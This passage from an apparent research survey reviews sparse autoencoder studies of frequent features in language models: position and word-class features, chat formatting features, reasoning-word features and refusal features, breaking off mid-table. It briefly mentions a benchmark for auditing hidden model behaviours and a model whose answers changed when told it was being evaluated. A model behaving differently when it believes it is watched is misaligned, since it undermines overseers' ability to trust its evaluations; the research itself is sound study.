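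Individual features often have a narrower or odder pattern than the class name suggests. In layer 2, feature 15089 is active on words that carry much of a passage's meaning. Its opposite, feature 13092, is active on function words such as "the" and "in", but also on proper nouns. In layer 3, feature 7507 is active mainly on proper nouns.

#### The next token's first letter

Alphabet features concern the next token rather than the current one. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix shows how much the feature directly raises or lowers each token's score. A feature counts as an alphabet feature if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it raises most, or of the 100 it lowers most, start with the same character, ignoring any leading space.

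In layer 25, the last layer, 114 features passed this test. Only 21 of them were dense, but they made up 20% of the layer's dense features, which implies a total of about 105. One feature for the letter R had a density of 16%, one for M 15% and one for U 11%. Others were narrower and active much less often, such as one for tokens starting with "br", which had a density of 0.6%.

Far fewer than 16% of English words start with R, so the R feature must often be active when the next word starts with another letter. It may be active whenever a word starting with R is plausible, or when the model is lowering the scores of such words. Sun and colleagues give densities for seven dense letter features (R, M, T, D, I, U and C), which add up to 99%, so an average of about one of them is active per token. The test doesn't show when these features are active, because it identifies them by their direct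 effect on the output and not by the text on which they are active.

#### The direction of greatest variance

The first principal component of a set of activation vectors is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Dense features might simply rebuild these components, because that would remove much of the reconstruction error. The 2025 workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reported that dense features align with the principal components.

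The later study of Gemma 2 2B supports a narrower claim. One antipodal pair of features consistently reconstructed most of the first component, but the other dense features overlapped little even with the first five components combined. Changing the SAE's size or L0 neither removed the features aligned with the first component nor added many more. Sun and colleagues found no immediate interpretation for these aligned features.

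In some models, a few extreme activations determine the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that such activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance on it. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) removed extremely long activation vectors from the data used to train SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. These vectors occurred most often in two of the smaller models, especially at the first token. In models like these, a first-token feature and a feature for the first principal component could be almost the same. It is unclear whether this explains the pair in Gemma 2 2B, but it would fit the first-token feature in GPT-2 small.

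### Features that are frequent in only one language

A ranking over mostly English text hides features that are very frequent in other languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, counted activity separately in 15 languages, with between about 40,000 and 120,000 tokens for each. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small multilingual model from Meta, and SAEs trained on the outputs of its MLP layers. A feature had to meet two conditions:

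1. In at least one language, it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples.
2. In every other language, its density was less than half of its highest density.

A feature with a density of 40% in Korean and 15% in Japanese would count as specific to Korean if it were also rare in the other languages. If its density in Japanese were 25% instead, it would count as shared. Of about two million features across all layers, 540 were specific to one language.

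Like any feature tied to one kind of text, these can have a low density in a mixed corpus. A feature that is active on 40% of Korean tokens and nowhere else has a density of only 0.4% if 1% of the tokens are Korean.

Some of the labels are too narrow for the features they describe. One Korean feature is labeled as being about King Sejong, the fifteenth-century ruler associated with the Korean alphabet, and a Thai feature as being about the word "Thailand". But to be selected, each feature had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and very few Korean sentences mention King Sejong. These labels can therefore describe only the strongest activations. Andrylie and colleagues tested their labels by having a language model use them to predict where each feature was active. On average, the model was right 85% of the time when it predicted that a feature was active, but it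 found only 64% of the active cases.

Together, the features reliably indicate a text's language, even when some individual labels are wrong. Andrylie and colleagues built a classifier that counts how many features for each language are active in a text and picks the language with the most. It identified the 15 languages almost as well as fastText, a widely used text classifier.

English is a partial exception. In the last layer, one English feature is active mostly on conversational and narrative text, and another on structural elements of formal writing such as dates, lists and references. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English features are more fine-grained and less often dense because English dominates the training data of both the model and the SAEs. A general English feature would be hard to recognise in a ranking based only on English text, because it would be active on many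 tokens without any obvious pattern. Some unexplained dense features in Gemma 2 2B could be general English features, but probably not many if Andrylie and colleagues are right.

### Newer models

Some newer SAEs have no dense features to rank. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models with an added penalty on very frequent features. With an aggressive version of the penalty, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens, measured over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excluding special tokens.

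The penalty partly determines which features of such an SAE are most frequent. For example, Gemma 3 could still represent position even if none of these features tracked it, because the SAE might spread the information over several less frequent features or leave it out of the reconstruction. Filtering the training data can have a similar effect. An SAE trained without the extreme activations that the Qwen Team removed is less likely to learn a frequent feature for the first token.

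*Qwen-Scope* also ranks features by how strongly they were active on a single answer, in which a Qwen3 model unexpectedly switched to Chinese after an English prompt. A Chinese-language feature was among the strongest. This ranking helped diagnose the faulty answer, but it doesn't show how often the feature is active on ordinary text.

### What the lists have in common

The comparison includes *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and others that gave preliminary interpretations.

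| Signal | Where researchers found it among the most frequent features |
|---|---|
| Position in the whole input | GPT-2 small (the two densest features); Gemma 2 2B; the workshop paper |
| Sentence and paragraph boundaries | Claude 3.5 Haiku (newlines, possible sentence ends); Gemma 2 2B (distance from a boundary) |
| Word class | Claude 3.5 Haiku (the densest feature); Gemma 2 2B (early layers) |
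| Long stretches of text | Gemma 2 2B (topic of a passage); the workshop paper |
| Repetition | GPT-2 small |
| First letter of the next token | Gemma 2 2B (last layer) |
| Numeric data | The workshop paper |

Position is the clearest case of agreement between the two models, and the agreement is more convincing because they handle position differently. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, so position is in the residual stream from the start. Gemma 2 has no such vectors and brings in position only through its attention layers, so its position features must reflect something the model computes.

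The boundary features are less alike. A newline feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku marks the boundary itself, while a paragraph feature in Gemma 2 2B changes gradually with distance from the boundary. When Anthropic compared its ten features with those in the workshop paper, only the content-word feature resembled any of them. Word-class features appear in both models but rank differently. The content-word feature was the densest in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while most of the word-class features in Gemma 2 2B were only slightly above the 10% threshold.

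Many of the differences between the lists probably come from what each group examined, so they are weak evidence of differences between the models. The GPT-2 list covers a single layer in the second half of the model, so it would leave out word-class features if they occur mainly in early layers. A cross-layer transcoder predicts only what the MLP layers add, so it doesn't need a feature for information that the residual stream carries along. The alphabet features were dense only in the last layer, so a study of any other layer would not have listed them.

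### Why these signals would be needed at almost every token

Most topics are absent from most text, so a feature about bridges can stay at zero while the model processes a recipe. But every token has a position in its sentence, and Sun and colleagues argue that this information is always relevant to prediction. Predicting whether a full stop comes next, for example, requires some information about how far into the sentence the current token is. The model may therefore keep this information in the same direction of the residual stream at every token, and the SAE then learns features for that direction.

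A feature can be dense without being noisy if it tracks a common property of text. For example, a feature that is active on the first quarter of every sentence has a density of 25%, however long the sentences are. If meaningful words make up about half of all tokens, a feature that is active on 40% of them and on nothing else has a density of 20%.

Word class and boundaries are useful at almost every step. After "the", a noun or adjective is likely and a full stop is very unlikely. A verb, preposition or comma may follow a noun. The second and ninth features in the list for Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to unlikely and possible sentence ends, which are relevant to predicting the next word whatever the text is about. Position in the whole input may be useful because it indicates how much earlier text the model can use.

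Usefulness for prediction doesn't explain the high density of every feature on the lists. Most text isn't repetitive, so a need to track repetition can't explain why the repetition feature in GPT-2 small is active on 20% of tokens. A need to mark the first token also can't explain activity on thousands of later ones. Usefulness is a good explanation only when the proposed property is common and the feature's weak activations fit it too.

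### The unexplained majority

Sun and colleagues report explaining fewer than half of the dense features in Gemma 2 2B. Chen and Batson found no plausible interpretation for four of the ten densest features in the list for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These shares aren't directly comparable, because Chen and Batson judged plausibility by eye, while Sun and colleagues counted a feature as explained if it passed one of a fixed set of tests.

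The share for Gemma 2 2B also depends on the cut-offs, which Sun and colleagues chose as reasonable values for illustration. Raising the cut-off for position from 0.4 to 0.6 would classify more features as unexplained, although we would understand them just as well as before. Some features that count as explained, such as the pair that follows the first principal component, have only a geometric description.

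The share of dense features that have been classified also varies by layer. In the last layer, 20% of dense features are alphabet features, and 40% align with a part of the residual stream linked to prediction uncertainty. If few features belong to both classes, close to 60% of that layer's dense features are classified. Less than half are classified across all layers together, so the share in the other layers must then be lower on average.

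Some unexplained features may respond to a property that the tests did not cover, possibly numeric data, which appears in the workshop paper but has no class of its own in the later study. Others may have no single meaning. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy combinations of several rare ones, which would make them frequent even though everything they represent is rare. McDougall and colleagues found that automatically generated explanations in Gemma 3 1B worked slightly less well for more frequent features, which is consistent with either possibility.

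A third possibility is that the SAE mixes signals that would be easy to understand separately. Dense features are often active together, and several different sets of directions can rebuild the same part of the residual stream equally well. Suppose a feature's direction combines m independent signals in equal amounts. Its correlation with each of them is then

1/√m

With two signals, this is 0.71, well above the cut-off of 0.4 for position features. With seven, it is 0.38, so the feature would fail the test for each signal even if all seven were simple measures of position. Anthropic similarly suggests that its four uninterpreted features might be parts of a larger group that makes sense only as a whole. Testing one feature at a time can't detect such a group, but a test could detect it by using all the dense features at once to predict a property, such as the distance from the last full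 stop.

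## Which formatting and discourse features recur when a chat model answers?

No published study seems to rank SAE features by how often they activate on chat traffic such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Neuronpedia's counts for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B come from chatbot conversations and could support such a ranking, but nobody appears to have sorted those features and interpreted the most frequent ones. The available evidence comes from studies with other aims, most of which looked for features that distinguish one model or one kind of answer from another.

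Such studies often remove the most frequent features on purpose. Anthropic calls many SAE features "boring" because they respond to syntax or to specific tokens. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in language models, filters out features that look low-level or syntactic before the auditing agent sees the list. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) excludes every feature with a density above 20% from its search for features linked to personality traits. These studies can show that a feature is common in chat, but not which features are the most common.

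### Template tokens and the start of an answer

Comparing a chat model with its own base model shows which features chat training added or strengthened. A crosscoder does this with one dictionary shared by two models. It reads both models' activations on the same token, computes a single list of feature activations f_j, and rebuilds each model's activation with its own decoder directions:

ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j^base + b^base

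ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

If a feature is useful only for rebuilding the chat model, its base direction should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖))

A value of 0.5 means the directions are equally long, and a value of 1 means the base direction is zero. Features above 0.9 count as chat-only.

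Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 features on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and LMSYS conversations. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only features, 40% of which were active mainly on template tokens, the turn markers in chat input. Other chat-only features responded to the kind of request, such as a request for a summary or for an answer of a certain length. One feature reached an activation of 57.1 when a user asked the model when it had been scared, but only 15.7 when the user asked when people are scared.

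The number of chat-only features depends heavily on the training method. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 of them, but about two thirds also helped explain the base model's activations. The L1 penalty grows with the length of both decoder directions, so training can push a base direction to zero even though the base model represents the feature. Training can also replace one shared feature with a base-only and a chat-only copy without increasing the penalty. With BatchTopK, only one of the 134 chat-only features was a false positive of this kind.

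Minder and colleagues tested how much template tokens matter by giving the later layers of the chat model the base model's activations everywhere except on template tokens, where they kept the chat model's own. They then compared the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. Over the second to tenth tokens of an answer, keeping the chat model's activations on template tokens closed roughly half of the gap that remained when all the activations came from the base model. That gap was more than three times as large over these early tokens as over whole answers. Much of the difference between the two models therefore arises on the template tokens and in the first few words of the answer. This makes sense because the template tokens that open the model's turn are the last ones it processes before it starts writing.

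Chat-only features were often more frequent than shared ones in both crosscoders. The method may partly explain this, because a shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so a feature that helps with only one has to be useful more often to be learned. A feature active only on template tokens can still have a low density, since these tokens make up a small part of most turns.

### Averaging the activations over a turn

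An ordinary SAE gives a separate list of features for every token. For a 200-token answer with 128 active features per token, that makes 25,600 activations to read. Der and colleagues shortened the list by averaging the residual stream over all tokens of a turn T,

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ_(t∈T) x_t

and training an SAE to rebuild x̄. Only the input changes, so the usual architecture and training code still work. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and the data were the assistant's turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 1.58 million turn averages from layer 19. The SAE had 32,768 features, with 128 active on an average turn. For comparison, Der and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE of the same size on 266 million individual tokens from the same data.

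Averaging removes token-level features because it dilutes activations that occur on only a few tokens. If the vector at each token is a weighted sum of feature directions, the turn average weights each direction by its average activation. Suppose that, in a 200-token answer, a feature for one word has an activation of 10 on a single token, and a feature for the topic has an activation of 1 on every token. The word feature averages 0.05 and the topic feature averages 1, so the topic feature contributes 20 times as much to the SAE's input. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps what changes slowly and removes what changes from token to token.

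Formatting can still show up after activations are averaged over a turn if it recurs. For example, a feature with an activation of 10 on each of 20 list markers averages 1 over a 200-token answer. Commas may also contribute a high average, but if that average is similar in every answer, the SAE can represent it in its bias instead of using a feature. Turn averaging should therefore favour properties that recur within a turn but differ between turns, such as topic, tone and layout.

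Der and colleagues chose one example by hand, a 351-token outline for a blog post about functional safety in cars, because it showed the contrast between the turn-averaged SAE and the ordinary one well. To get a feature list for the whole turn from the ordinary SAE, they summed each feature's activation over all tokens and kept the 128 highest. Both SAEs had features for the outline's format. The turn-averaged SAE had one for outlines with Roman numerals, and the ordinary SAE had one for bullets, section markers and list items. The turn-averaged SAE also had features for car advice and for safety standards and regulation. The ordinary SAE's list had neither, but included features for general business prose and for the word "design".

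They also ran two larger comparisons on 2,000 held-out turns, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| Test | Judge's task | Turn-averaged SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Pick the right turn out of ten from the feature labels | 74% correct | 95% correct |
| Coverage | Choose the list that describes the turn more completely | Preferred in 77% of comparisons | Preferred in 23% |

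The ordinary SAE does better at discrimination because its labels often mention specific words, which make a turn easy to recognise. It scores 95% with features ranked by their maximum activation in the turn, and 87% with features ranked by summed activation.

The coverage result is less certain. The 77% comes from Anthropic's summary of the work, while the paper reports 79.7% against the ordinary SAE with maximum activations and 87.9% on average against all four alternatives, two of which were weak. An appendix shows that the result also depends on the judge. When the start of its reply was prefilled, Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged list in only 49% of comparisons, no better than chance. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, preferred it in 63% or 83%, depending on whether its reply was prefilled. A measure without a judge, the similarity between the feature labels and a summary of the turn,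 also favoured turn averaging, but only by 0.663 to 0.647 over summed activations. The labels may explain part of the advantage, because the language model that wrote them saw whole turns for one SAE and individually marked tokens for the other.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far averaging shifts an SAE's features away from surface details. They trained SAEs on averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text, using the base model Qwen3.5-9B. They then sampled 1,000 features and checked whether at least six of each feature's ten strongest passages shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. In the chunk-averaged SAE, 34.8% of features passed, about twice the 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but about two thirds still failed. Wang and colleagues note that an average preserves surface details as well as meaning,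 so they also trained an SAE to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk, which should reward information that the two chunks share.

### How often formatting features are active

The closest thing to frequency data for chat is in another appendix of the turn-averaging study. Der and colleagues had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be concise or to be thorough. They ranked features by the ratio of their average activations in the two sets of answers, and listed the top ten for each of eight traits along with their densities on held-out data. These are some of the features for formatting and conversational routine:

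| Shortened label | SAE | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Short affirmations and positive feedback | Turn-averaged | 19.4% |
| Friendly farewells and closing pleasantries | Turn-averaged | 17.8% |
| Very brief definitions or single-phrase answers | Turn-averaged | 13.6% |
| Numbered lists of information or recommendations | Turn-averaged | 10.0% |
| List items, numbered steps and sentence boundaries | Ordinary | 12.5% |
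| Yes/no or true/false at the start of an answer | Ordinary | 8.3% |
| Exclamation marks and sentence-final punctuation | Ordinary | 7.9% |
| Newlines after sentence ends in expressive text | Ordinary | 7.3% |
| Section headers about chemical synthesis or safety | Ordinary | 5.8% |

The average density in both SAEs is 128/32,768, or 0.39%, so the numbered-list feature is about 26 times as frequent as the average feature, and the farewell feature is about 46 times as frequent. In the turn-averaged SAE, a feature's density equals the share of turns in which it is active, because each turn is a single sample.

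The table shows that such features are common, but it is not a ranking. It includes only features that differed between two sets of answers, and the 20% limit removed more frequent features. A general feature for headings or code blocks could be missing because it didn't differ between the sets or because it was too frequent. The lists contain only narrower features, such as one for chemistry headers and another for running and serialising Python code.

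Many of the labels are also too narrow for the densities. One turn-averaged feature, labelled as role-playing evil personas that promise to fulfil harmful requests, has a density of 19.6%. A fifth of the assistant's turns are unlikely to do this, so the label probably fits only the strongest examples. The ordinary SAE has a feature for the tokens that spell out "GPT" and its expansion, with a density of 2.4%. If that is a share of tokens, the feature is active on one token in 42, which is far too many for the label. The figure may instead be a share of turns, which would make the densities of the two SAEs easier to compare.

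A label can also be wrong about the property that the strongest examples share. In the study's best-known example, the model says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The label suggests that the model represents its own mistake, but the feature may represent only the puzzle, because its strongest examples are all wrong answers to nearly the same one. If the model usually gets these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle alone would have the same strongest examples, and a language model writing the label could notice the errors even if the feature didn't represent them. Giving the model the correct answer, 88, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the feature stayed equally active, "digit-exclusion number puzzles" would be the better label.

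### Comparing the response styles of different models

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses turn share to compare how different models write. It passes many models' answers through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each feature, it subtracts the turn share in one model's answers from the turn share in another's. It relabels the 200 features with the largest differences, has a language model turn them into hypotheses, and checks each hypothesis by having another model judge the answers directly.

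Jiang and colleagues compared xAI's Grok-4 with nine other leading models of the time on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. Across five generations of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs, and personalised offers to follow up became common from GPT-4.1 onward. Formatting and tone also changed with the system prompt. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, its answers to programming problems showed structured thinking 19 points more often.

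The same approach can trace a stock phrase back to the training data. In a sample of 10,000 examples used to train the chat model Tulu-3, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for hope in the response. This was because many of the mathematical answers ended with the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 learned to use the sentence, and also used it when answering some programming problems that had several parts and featured a character.

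These comparisons describe the text, not the inner workings of the models that wrote it, because every feature belongs to the reader model. Subtraction also hides features that are equally common in every model's answers. If a feature for sentence ends is active in every answer from every model, its turn share is 100%, but the difference between models is zero, so it never appears in the results.

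### Words that mark doubt or a change of plan

Models trained to reason at length before answering often write words such as "perhaps", "however", "alternatively" and "wait". Features active around these words could be active often in reasoning and rarely in other text. Researchers disagree about whether such features represent the reasoning or only the words.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and selected ten words that were much more common in the reasoning. They then scored each of the 65,536 features of an SAE for layer 19:

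ReasonScore_i = r_i · H_i^α − n_i

Here r_i is feature i's share of the total average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and n_i is its share everywhere else. H_i measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 when all ten are equal. At the paper's setting of α = 0.7, a feature that is equally active around only two of the words keeps 43% of r_i. The score therefore excludes features for a single word but can still include features for a group of words.

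Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 features with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. None of the 46 had a close match in an SAE trained on the base model with ordinary text, but 51% to 60% did after further training on both the reasoning model and reasoning text. They then steered the model by adding one feature's decoder direction at a time, at twice that feature's maximum activation. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, the best feature raised accuracy from 93.2% to 95.4%. A different feature made the reasoning 20.5% longer.

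The steering results are weaker evidence than they appear from these two numbers. A gain of 2.2 points is 11 problems, and Galichin and colleagues had chosen the features partly for their performance on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may be luck. Of the 46 features, nine improved accuracy by at least half a point in the first round, and eight lowered it by two to four points. Better answers did not always come with longer reasoning. The feature with the largest gain on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7% while making the reasoning slightly shorter.

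Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to disprove the interpretation of such features. They ran their tests in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose maximum activation best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, measured by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation. They tested these features in two stages:

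1. They inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated a feature into text without reasoning. In the different settings, 45% to 90% of features became noticeably more active.
2. For features that passed the first test, Gemini 3 Pro wrote text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that were meant not to. None of the 248 features they examined tracked reasoning reliably under both kinds of attack.

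Even features that did not depend on single words often responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs might tend to capture such cues. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue direction of length 1 and a varied part, also of typical length 1, spread over 100 other directions, so that each has a typical weight of only 0.1. If the sparsity penalty shrinks every weight by 0.3 and sets smaller ones to zero, the cue keeps a weight of 0.7 and almost all of the varied part disappears. If reasoning varies this way while the word "wait" stays the same, the SAE retains the word and loses most of the reasoning. The calculation assumes an idealised dictionary, so it shows how the problem could arise, but not that every feature arises this way.

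Wang and colleagues show a feature that is active on "wait" both in backtracking and in text without reasoning. For such a feature, "the word *wait*" would be a sufficient label, and "backtracking" would be an overstatement, even if the strongest examples all come from passages in which the model changes its plan. The word can appear without any change of plan, as in "Please wait by the entrance," and a model can turn back from a blocked route and try another without using the word.

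The critique by Ma and colleagues does not directly refute the 46 features. They included the same SAE, and 59% to 77% of its candidate features responded to inserted words, but they selected those candidates by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore. Their second test is also demanding, with up to ten rounds of attempts to make each feature fail. Many features with uncontroversial labels might fail it too, because even highly interpretable features may not activate on text that closely resembles their own examples.

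Steering cannot distinguish between the two interpretations, because both predict similar results. A feature that only makes "wait" more likely could still lengthen the reasoning, since the model may check its work after writing the word. When Ma and colleagues steered a different model, Gemma 3 12B, with three of their own candidates, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Steering with such features can therefore reduce accuracy, but this result provides little evidence about the features that Galichin and colleagues chose.

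Neither side disputes that some features are much more active around words of doubt and revision, and that adding these features can change how long a model reasons. The evidence that any single feature represents the reasoning itself is weak, though the model may still have such a representation. After Wang and colleagues removed the telltale words from reasoning texts, their chunk-averaged SAE still detected 66% of the cases of backtracking, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. The activations therefore contain information about backtracking even without the usual words, but features trained on single tokens mostly miss it.

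## How often are refusal features active?

Refusal features are active in most or all of the refusals that researchers have examined, partly because researchers usually select them for being active in refusals. No study seems to have used a representative sample of conversations to measure how often the same features are active across everything a chat model writes.

### Declining to help and declining to guess

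A chat model may refuse a request because answering could do harm or because it lacks the information to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In a set, one prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number, which nobody can know, and another for a real person's, which should not be disclosed. The other two prompts are near copies of these without the problem, and the model answers them normally.

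Son and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each prompt in three chat models and a retrained version of each. To get a direction for each of the two kinds of refusal, they subtracted the average activation for the answered copies from the average for the refused prompts. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, so even there they were similar but not identical.

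A classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their answered copies was also right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. A feature found by studying safety refusals may therefore respond to both kinds of refusal, but one found by studying knowledge refusals may reveal little about safety. The choice of layer also matters, because signals specific to one kind appear mainly in the later layers.

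Two papers from November 2026 support a partial overlap between abstention and refusal. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as distinct but not independent, and *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports partly shared directions for ambiguous questions, limits of knowledge and safety.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features in 11 groups of prompts, including harmful requests, requests with missing information and requests that treat the model as a human being. They found a core of features shared across the groups and a long tail of features for particular topics or styles of refusal. A core feature should therefore be active in a larger share of all refusals than a feature for one style, even if the style feature is active in every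 refusal of that style.

### Frequency within refusals and frequency overall

Suppose 2% of a chat model's answers are refusals, and a feature is active in all of them and in 5% of the other answers. The feature is then active in 6.9% of all answers, with refusals contributing 2 percentage points and other answers contributing 4.9. Only 29% of the answers in which it is active are refusals, because other answers are so much more common.

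In general, let r be the share of answers that are refusals, a the share of refusals in which the feature is active, and b the share of other answers in which it is active. Its turn share among answers is

p = r·a + (1 − r)·b

and the share of its active answers that are refusals is r·a / p. A feature can have a = 100% and still be a poor sign of refusal when r is small. Its density can be far lower than its turn share if it is active on only a few tokens per answer.

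Joad and colleagues rank features by a measured version of a − b. They take a from harmful prompts that the model refused and b from harmless prompts that it answered, and they read both at the token just before the answer. This score removes features that are equally common in both groups, such as a feature for the start of any answer. But it ignores r, so features with equal scores can behave very differently in use:

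| Feature | a | b | a − b | Turn share if r = 2% | Refusals among active answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 20% | 80 points | 21.6% | 9% |
| Y | 80% | 0% | 80 points | 1.6% | 100% |

In this hypothetical example, ranking features by how often they are active across all answers would put X far above Y, although only Y reliably indicates a refusal.

### Qwen3-1.7B and events after its training cutoff

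*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives real values of a and b for knowledge refusals. Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, was asked 784 factual questions. It answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. Kazei then applied a Qwen-Scope SAE with 32,768 features, 50 of them active per token, to the last layer. The activations come from only the last token of each prompt, so the percentages are shares of questions and don't measure activity during the answer.

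| Feature | What Kazei takes it to mark | Active in refusals | Active in wrong answers | Refusals among active cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2191 | The usual opening of a refusal | 100% | 49% | 43% |
| 17077 | Formal, official language | 97% | 40% | 47% |
| 4314 | Hedging | 82% | 12% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the counts of refused and wrong answers, excluding correct ones. Of the three features, 2191 is active most often in refusals but is the least specific to them. Refusals are also unusually common in this sample, at 27% of the refused and wrong answers. If they made up 2% and the other rates stayed the same, refusals would account for only 4% of the cases in which feature 2191 was active and 12% of those in which feature 4314 was active.

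The strength of feature 2191's activation separates refusals from wrong answers somewhat better than whether it is active at all. Its average activation was 268 on refusals and 93 on wrong answers. It was active in about half of the wrong answers, so its average there when active was about 190. A higher activation threshold would therefore lower its count more in wrong answers than in refusals.

#### An opening phrase or a decision to refuse?

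Feature 2191 mainly promotes versions of the word "as", and nearly all the refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei steered with the feature on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, every answer switched to a typical refusal opening, but at most 30% of the full answers became refusals. The rest still gave an answer, since a sentence that begins "As of 2024" can continue with a film director's name, even an incorrect one. Forcing "As" as the first word produced refusals in 37% of cases, which is too close to 30% to distinguish with so few questions. The feature therefore seems to control the opening phrase, and what follows depends on the rest of the computation.

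Feature 14034 was active in 97% of refusals. It is called an apology feature because its decoder direction promotes words such as "Sorry" and "Oops", but those words never appeared in the refusals. Steering with it at the strengths that had been enough for feature 2191 produced no apologetic openings in 60 answers. At the higher strength, 13 of 30 answers began with "There". Kazei interprets the feature as a marker of an apologetic register that the model doesn't put into words. Alternatively, the promoted words may describe the feature poorly.

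#### Recent dates as a confounder

All 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly every question about such events named a year. The prompts that most strongly activated feature 2191 were also about recent dates, such as an album release in November 2024. A feature for recent dates would be active in all of these refusals even if it had nothing to do with refusing. Comparing refusals with all wrong answers doesn't rule out that feature 2191 is such a feature, because 39% of the wrong answers were about earlier events.

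In a separate test, Kazei controlled for the cutoff by using only questions about recent events. A classifier using the model's activations distinguished refusals from wrong answers 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier using only the question. The activations therefore contain information beyond the date about whether the model will refuse. The test doesn't show how much of feature 2191's activity reflects that information.

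#### Different models refuse at very different rates

The value of r varies greatly between models. Of the recent-event questions that each model did not answer correctly, Qwen3-1.7B refused 37%, Gemma 2 2B 55% and Llama 3.2 3B 97.5%. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works, Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7% and Llama 3.2 3B refused 63%. A perfect refusal feature, active in every refusal and in no other answer, would therefore be active in 1.7% of Qwen's PopQA answers and 63% of Llama's, so comparing its rank in the two models would mainly measure how often each model refuses.

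### Choosing a feature from the words of one refusal

He and colleagues looked for refusal features during the answer instead of before it. They wrote one example, in which a user asks how to hack into a computer system and the assistant apologises and declines. They then recorded which features of their SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B were active on the assistant's words. The selection had three steps:

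1. They measured how often each feature was active across the tokens of the refusal and how strongly.
2. They kept features that were active on at least five of those tokens.
3. They tried out the remaining features and chose the one that was most effective for steering.

Frequency is only a weak first filter here. The refusal is a single sentence of roughly 14 tokens, so a dense feature that is active on 40% of all tokens, independently from token to token, would pass the five-token test 72% of the time even if it had no connection to refusal. A feature for formal sentences or for the start of an answer could pass even more easily. Such features are excluded mainly in the third step.

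The filter can also exclude real refusal features. A feature that is active only on "sorry", or only on the token before the answer begins, would fail the filter even if it were active in every refusal. With a single example about hacking, a feature for computer security could also pass.

He and colleagues then added the chosen feature's direction while each model answered safe and unsafe prompts from three collections. The figures are refusal rates without and with steering:

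| Model | Prompts | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
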